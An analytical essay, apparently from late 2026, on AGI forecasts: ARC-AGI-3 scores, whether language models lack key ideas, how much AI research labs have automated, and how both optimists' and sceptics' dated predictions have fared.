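GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, with the same weights. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. The gap between the scores shows roughly how much a model loses when it has to rely on its notes alone.

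ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for the earlier Astra at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort raised the model's score by 24 points when it had only its notes, but by almost nothing when its reasoning was preserved, perhaps because with notes alone it had to keep working out things it had already understood. Some models also do much better with notes than others. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

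Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) covers the dispute over these results (a harness is the software around a model). The harness clearly matters a great deal. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was preserved and the record condensed. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. But before the change it had scored 13.33% on the public games and lower on the unpublished ones, so tripling gives about 40% at most. Most of the rise to 99.9% must have come from something other than these settings, and the obvious candidate is a better model.

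A more elaborate harness could also do much of that work. Zeng and colleagues had Sol write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights, though the team reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. People had to design this procedure in July, but by September, according to ARC Prize, Astra was turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them.

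Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Language models can now learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, and at least as efficiently as people if the rules are simple and the feedback is immediate. But developers can still train models on the public games and others like them, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would learn something completely unlike its training.

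It provides even less evidence about continual learning. Each game is short, and the model's weights don't change across the games. The games also require only basic knowledge, so they don't involve the long chain of new concepts in Byrnes's example.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and sees its symbolic rules as vindicating his own approach. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended work. Epoch AI's trial on real work two months later supports that expectation so far.

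### What Chollet's foundation thinks is missing

Chollet used to think that language models were holding the field back. In 2024, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation he co-founded, was enthusiastic about systems that repeatedly refine their answers but said that AGI still required new ideas.

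The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Faisal reports that it takes the 2026 results to show that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, once someone has formalised them. It thinks the same abilities, namely acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring, explain the ARC-AGI-3 scores. It now thinks AI lacks the ability to invent, meaning to create new ideas rather than apply known ones, and plans to test this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

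## Could language models supply the ideas they lack?

If AI can't yet invent, as ARC Prize thinks, the missing ideas still have to come from people, from people working with language models, or from the models themselves. Many researchers therefore take a middle position. They think today's methods lack something, but that researchers may find it fairly soon, perhaps with the models' help.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found before AGI, according to Transformer. If none do, he thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says AI is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

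On this view, the critics' case matters much less in practice. Even if LeCun is right that next-token prediction is the wrong method, superintelligence could still arrive soon, because a company with enough chips and researchers can change its method. It could even adopt one from a rival, such as LeCun's or Silver's company.

### How long does a missing idea take to find?

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to put numbers on this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. One common version gives the chance that it ends within the next *s* years as

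s / (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important invention within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of an advance that big within about five years is also 25%. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm predict about the same wait. Needing a new paradigm therefore doesn't imply that AGI is far off.

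Some of his Astral Codex Ten readers objected that this is a statistical argument from a single data point. One defender compared it to waiting for a rare item in a video game. If you don't know how rare the item is, the longer you have waited, the longer you should expect to wait. Another reader accepted this reasoning for cases of complete ignorance, but pointed out that the gaps between AI breakthroughs have been shrinking, which would suggest an earlier date.

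The answer also depends on how fundamental the missing idea is. Chain-of-thought reasoning was about two years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equal advance within eight months. Neural networks are about 70 years old, which gives a 25% chance within 23 years. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong when it turned to language models. Even for the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance that an equal advance will take more than 27 years. This is a poor forecast, but it is a reason not to be sure that the wait will be long.

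Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on the formula. While scaling works, he says, the leading companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm. If it stopped working, they would all try the proposals they already had. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, but the data centres now exist. He expects a new paradigm to start from the level of capability at which language models stall and to progress at about the same rate.

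### The same gap might block the search

Byrnes had already disputed much of this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He agrees that a new paradigm is coming, probably within 5 to 25 years, because the human brain proves that a better learning algorithm exists. But he doesn't expect it to continue the old trend. He guesses that a system with human-level intelligence could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, and that turning the first impressive version into a superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work.

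A commenter replied that a weak version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models, so progress would stay fairly smooth. Another commenter added that evolution built the brain in small steps, so each part must have been useful by itself. Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would probably learn worse if it also imitated text. He also said that early versions might do nothing that language models can't already do, so the system would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished.

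Nobody can settle this before the method exists. But Byrnes's view gives little reason to hope that the limits of language models will give people much more time, since he expects a faster transition than Alexander does.

They also disagree about how much language models will help with the search. Byrnes sees them as just another research tool, and his reason is the strongest reply to the middle position. If models can't build new concepts on top of other new concepts, they can't do the long research needed to fix that problem.

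In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Byrnes accepted that a language model might come up with a major new mathematical concept when existing knowledge already points towards it, but did not accept that it could then build a field on that concept within its context. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years without new training data, could develop science from scratch, as people did.

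Shapira suggested a patch in which a supervising program takes notes on the model's work and starts another training run every few days. Byrnes thinks such open-ended learning needs a different paradigm, but he hasn't shown that repeated retraining must fail. For the indirect route, retraining would only have to work until the models found something better, not for thousands of years.

Adam Marblestone described the optimists' hope to the publication Transformer: even if scaling doesn't solve continual learning automatically, a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks leaving the current paradigm will be too hard for language models.

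The older evidence supports him. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts shallow optimisations with ideas that need real insight. One such idea was to apply a pattern from a 2015 image-processing network to the layers of a transformer, which cut a training run from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes. On several 2025 benchmarks, AI agents found "surface-level speedups" but no new algorithms.

Those models are now out of date. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, the kind of discovery the agents of 2025 failed to make. Byrnes had also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem whose solution might be simple in hindsight yet stay hidden for a long time, whatever the reward. A year later, Claude helped to prove it. So models can contribute ideas that generations of experts missed, at least when a proof can confirm them. A new learning algorithm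 can't be confirmed by proof, but researchers can run it and see how well it learns. If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs very little computation, a company could have its agents run thousands of these tests.

### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

Several companies have published figures on how much of their research AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without any help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

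An agent's success rate doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a person needs three hours to do each task and half an hour to check an agent's attempt, and redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Task | Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
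| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| Checks on training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| Inference programming | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |

On these assumptions, agents saved almost none of the time in March and nearly a third of it in October. Below a success rate of about 17%, they would have added more time than they saved. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still contain useful work and a person can do something else while the agent is running.

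The 46% is a share of the tasks people chose to hand over, not of all research. Researchers presumably don't hand over tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% understates progress.

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents wrote code, monitored runs and fixed broken infrastructure so well that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. But high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human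 intervention.

OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The indirect route requires much more, because finding a missing idea is not a well-defined task.

Even so, use is growing quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 a day according to the November report. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

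### Different pictures at Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more computation and organisational investment.

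The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Under that definition, both statements could be true, because AI might do a lot of useful work while each further gain becomes harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. But the October statement deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers, because it came with measurements and the November one apparently didn't.

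In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research will soon be automated from end to end. The best public evidence about the company is an outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably explains most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

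This is more impressive because the baseline period falls almost entirely after April 2024, when Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise faster. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI has added at least half of the old pace.

Outsiders can't check this, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure what it shows.

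METR also tests publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from that work, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any scenario in which AGI is far away. OpenAI's 46% is close to half, but it measures success on tasks of one length that people had already decided to delegate, so the share of all research that AI has automated must be lower.

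Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that automated research could speed up progress with the familiar kind of AI or change the nature of AI itself. All the companies' figures so far are about the first possibility. A lab could double its pace by fixing bugs sooner and running more experiments without getting closer to an idea that nobody is looking for.

### When half the work is automatic

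Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, expresses Kapoor and Narayanan's point that the slowest part of research limits the whole. Suppose a project's steps have to follow one another, and AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and for free while people do the rest as before. The project then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If AI does half the work, a 100-day project takes 50 days, and faster or cheaper AI can't shorten it further.

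| Share of the work AI does instantly | Days for the project | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 75% | 25 | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work. In a 100-day project, automating the first half saves 50 days but only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% automated saves just nine days and makes research another ten times faster. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that later ones will be modest too.

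The same arithmetic limits what the critics can conclude from a single missing skill. Suppose that models never learn to choose good research questions, and that choosing them takes 5% of a researcher's time. If AI did everything else instantly, research could still be up to 20 times as fast, with people making all the choices. The missing skill would block progress only if the work couldn't be divided this way, for example because people have good ideas only while struggling with the details.

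That calculation assumes that only labour is in short supply, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose researchers spend 40 of the project's 100 days waiting for training runs. If AI did all the human work instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. Running the experiments side by side doesn't help if they have to share the same chips.

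OpenAI's September report suggests that its researchers have more experiments to run than their chips can handle. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used on Astra-class models for certain reinforcement learning work fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers redirected the chips so quickly that increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

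When experiments are scarce, progress depends on how many a lab can run and how much it learns from each. Agents can increase the number by writing more efficient code. If each experiment needs half the computation, the lab can run twice as many. Agents could also choose better experiments. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement and better choices raise that to one in ten, the pace doubles on the same chips. But choosing what to try and recognising an important result are the skills in which the agents did worst in the trials by Kapoor's team and Epoch AI. A shortage of chips makes those skills the most valuable and reduces the benefit of the models' greatest strength, which is supplying large amounts of cheap labour.

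### Getting good at what the data centre can measure

Even fully automated AI research might not lead to general superintelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that such research would produce systems superhuman at coding and benchmarks but not at most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

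Tom Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Companies build practice environments one at a time. He cites one supplier, Mechanize, where an engineer spends a week fixing a single failure observed in a leading model. He sees no reason why automating AI research should suddenly end the need for this work.

Reed argues that for most kinds of work, the material to practise on doesn't exist. Code is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself. In other fields, people mostly write descriptions and advice. The internet has plenty of writing about how to negotiate, but few records of negotiations that include every move and its result. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Greater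 sample efficiency wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

Reed also doesn't think an automated lab could simulate what it needs, because it would have no way to tell whether the simulation was right. He notes that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, even though programming is one of the easiest fields to grade. He adds that in business and politics, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can know from inside a data centre which product customers will prefer, because the customers haven't chosen yet.

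Reed still expects superintelligence to come, but more slowly, as companies use their models throughout the economy and learn from the results.

Some evidence since May fits his argument. An automated lab that relied only on benchmarks would have missed how far GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's trial of real work.

The best reply is that the lab could try to improve the AI's ability to learn, instead of training it in every skill in advance. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design that did not evolve for any of them. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice. An AI with an equally good learning algorithm could be deployed without knowing how to run a company and learn to do so afterwards.

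Reed anticipates this reply and asks how an isolated lab could tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems on which to compare algorithms. He says evolution had such a set. But a lab has more to work with than he allows. It can train a system on some fields and then measure how quickly it learns new ones, such as an unfamiliar programming language, game or branch of mathematics. It can also use old records as real-world tests by asking a system to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. These tests would still favour fields that leave good records, so a system could become quick at learning mathematics but remain slow at learning to deal with people.

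Reed is right that no one can learn what particular customers want without dealing with them, but this is also true of a brilliant graduate in her first week at work. How long this would delay the new system depends on how much experience it needs. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it could master many jobs within months, and its copies could share what each had learned. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, the slow progress through the economy that Reed describes would be much more likely.

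## How the forecasts of both sides have fared

Both sides have also made dated forecasts, and some of the dates have passed. A forecast can be scored only if something could have proved it wrong, which excludes much of what the best-known people have said. In February 2025, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view", and no event could contradict that. LeCun said the same month that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (both quoted in Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He set no deadline, and after any success he could say that the developers had done more than just scale up.

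LeCun had been more specific in October 2024, when he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and might take much longer, as Sarma and colleagues report. His forecast has held for two years, a short test for such a forecast. It overlaps with Pachocki's view that superintelligence could be less than a decade away, so the two men disagree more about the method than about the date.

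Marcus titled a March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". On any broad measure of ability, he was wrong. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that people have kept predicting such walls since then and that AI has never hit one. Marcus's complaint that the models are unreliable has held up better, and so has his September 2026 forecast that GPT-6 Astra would have trouble with open-ended work.

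### Ruthenis's list after 21 months

Ruthenis took more risks. In March 2025, *A Bear Case* set out a whole list of expectations, several of which one can now check.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring "nothing paradigm-shifting" | fair for GPT-5, wrong for GPT-6 |
| Reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | mostly right in 2025, doubtful since |
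| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | about nine months too early |
| Longer reasoning won't lead to "math being solved" | wrong, or close to it |
| The case for rival views will "evaporate" by the end of 2025 | wrong |
| No AGI and no "autonomous 10x engineers" from language models by the 2030s | open |

GPT-5 was exactly on trend, according to Wiblin, but the public saw it as a flop. Ruthenis's forecast for GPT-6 is harder to score, because it was about a vastly larger model that OpenAI might train by 2029, and OpenAI gave the name to a model it released in 2026. Still, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is more than the "subtle quality-of-life improvements" and meaningless benchmark jumps that Ruthenis expected.

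His expectations about generalisation largely held in 2025. *AI in 2025* found that models improved at some things developers had explicitly optimised for, such as coding and vision, but did not improve hugely at everything else. Later gains in forecasting and medical diagnosis fit his claim less well, although both fields have clear right answers. Wiblin reports that models still struggle to run businesses, where there are few clear right answers, in experiments that include simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

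FrontierMath is the only case where the sceptic expected faster progress than occurred. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra still expected the best score on its easier tiers to reach only about 80% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier that September, according to QbitAI.

Ruthenis also expected that by the end of 2025 there would be little reason to doubt his outlook. Instead, in December, programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects alone. In October, Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

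### The exception for mathematics

Ruthenis made one exception to his forecasts. If AI solved mathematics, he wrote, he couldn't say what would follow, and his other forecasts might no longer hold. Twenty months later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts another 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, each solving a well-known open problem. Mathematicians still have plenty to do, but mathematics is much closer to being solved than Ruthenis expected.

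By then, however, he had narrowed the exception. In *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a follow-up from later in 2025, he argued that language models could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent. A person can keep only about seven things in mind and learn only so much in a lifetime. A model can often recall an obscure but suitable theorem when a mathematician would have to invent something. He gave language models about an 80% chance of being a dead end and a 5% chance of already being generally intelligent.

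He made this change before the proof, so it wasn't an excuse, and it fits part of what happened. Dunn described the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as a synthesis of well-known ideas, which is what Ruthenis's argument predicts. Claude's suggestion of a chain of √X lifts fits less well. Alpöge thought it would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and they would be unlikely to react that way to something they could look up.

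The change also made his view harder to test. Solved mathematics might have refuted his whole original outlook, but all four scenarios in the follow-up allow for it. He had also said that good play at Pokémon would change his mind. When Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, Ruthenis replied that the game is a weak test because its structure keeps a player on course. He kept his main conclusion and still thought that deep learning generalised badly and needed too much data.

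### The optimists' dates

In his best-known forecast, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Sixteen months later, according to Wiblin, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code at 80%. Amodei therefore missed his date, though not by much, even at the company where he was most likely to be right. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does, as Google DeepMind's figures showed.

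His company's forecasts of "powerful AI", roughly the same thing as his country of geniuses, have been less steady.

| Made in | By | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| August 2025 | Clark | "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Nobel level in several fields within one to two years |
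| February 2026 | Amodei | about 50% within one to three years |

No outcome could refute Amodei's October 2024 forecast, because the word "could" commits him to very little. Anthropic's March 2025 statement is firmer and has a few months left to come true, but it will probably fail. The best models may have reached Nobel level in mathematics, but in Epoch AI's November trial they still fell short of Epoch's ordinary employees. For the forecast to come true, an unreleased model would have to be far ahead of the public ones. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* rejected Clark's schedule at the time, partly because Amodei's earlier projections had already fallen short.

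In March 2025 the goal was forecast to be about two years away, and in February 2026 the forecast was still about two years. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar "moving horizon" in older forecasts, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of the date, though the researchers note that the data on this are limited.

Altman did better with the one target that has come due. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI would have an AI research intern in 2026, and in September of that year the company announced that it had one. However, OpenAI both defined the goal and judged the result. The harder target, a true automated AI researcher, is due in March 2028.

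The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027, takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Those dates are still ahead, but the forecasters have already revised their estimates twice. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had. In early 2026, after coding agents improved sharply, they moved their estimates earlier. They deserve credit for revising publicly, but two revisions in opposite directions within about four months are a reason not to put much weight on the exact year.

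### What forecasters without a side missed

Both camps have made wrong forecasts. Just before Alpöge's announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved around 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

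Claude did worse, giving a 0.05% chance for a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance is the same every day, the Metaculus median of 2035 implies a little under 1% for any 40 days, so Claude's estimate was less than a tenth of that. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake had been to overlook that the question suggested someone might already have the proof.

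In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest asking him, the evening before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more. Within about a week, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, a jump Mowshowitz calls an overreaction. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

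Cotra's forecasts for 2026 covered more than mathematics. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her review of how they stood on August 13.

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Games | play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player: not done |
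| Logistics | organise a child's party: unclear | organise a 100-guest wedding: far off |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film: close | make a ten-minute festival film: not done |
| Game design | make a simple visual novel: probably done | make a first-rate text game: not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

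Her percentages implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December, and by mid-August it had reached about four. She judged that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The paper counts only in spirit, because the models had proved enough results to fill one but several people doubted that the models could explain those results well enough to write it.

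For 2025, she instead overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she badly underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion by that December, and the figure was $30.5 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. By July of that year, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to pass $200 billion by year-end.

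### What 475 researchers thought in early 2025

Critics often cite a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder, and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

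The sample may have skewed the result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies. A survey of company staff would be skewed the other way. The question also covers all current approaches, not only language models, and is limited to scaling, so someone who expected language models to invent the missing pieces could still have answered "very unlikely".

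The survey's age is a bigger problem. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so most respondents had seen little of reasoning models and nothing of the agents and proofs that followed. Grace and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers in October 2025, but its answers are even older, because they collected them in 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the median for automating all human labour was 2116.

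In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though it didn't repeat the earlier survey's question about scaling. The most confident quarter of experts said at least 81%, and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. Assuming the same chance each year for 15 years, those figures work out to about 10% and 2% a year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following September, a date that would have surprised even the most confident experts.

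Sarma and colleagues, whose study appeared in April 2026, trace the experts' disagreement to three questions: whether scaling is enough or AGI needs a new approach, how fast AGI will change the economy once it exists, and how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level. Experts who expect scaling to be enough predict AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who expect a new approach give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. A third group mainly doubts that the economy will change quickly, and its members can hold almost any view about the technology. They add that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. No one has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, because no forecast date for it has passed yet.

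### The questions that get asked

Forecasts that named a limit failed worst, especially in mathematics, where even people with no stake in the dispute were off by about a decade. Forecasts that named a prerequisite also failed, though less conspicuously. In 2025, many commentators said that agents wouldn't do useful work until researchers had solved continual learning or built better world models. Wiblin saw no progress on either when agents became useful that December. The models had simply become less likely to get any one step wrong.

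The optimists were most wrong about when AI would be able to do whole jobs. They foresaw that models would get much better at programming and mathematics, but they expected broad competence to follow sooner than it has. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) notes that AI did superhuman research before it could act on its own across the real world, although companies were training it for both.

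The optimists' record looks better than it should because forecasts are easiest to score on tasks with a clear result, which are also the tasks developers can train models on. Cotra concedes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. Even METR's measurements have this problem. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An increase in that length doesn't show what the tasks it never completes have in common.

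The outcome of a forecast also favors one theory over another only if the theories imply different probabilities for it. Suppose you think it equally likely that models are becoming generally capable and that they are improving only at checkable work. If the first theory implied a 90% chance of a great mathematical proof this year and the second implied 75%, seeing the proof should raise your confidence in the first only from 50% to 55%. If they instead implied a 50% and a 5% chance that a model would plan and run a large wedding without help, seeing that happen should raise your confidence in the first to 91%. In August, Cotra was sure that nobody had yet held such a wedding, because she would have heard about it.
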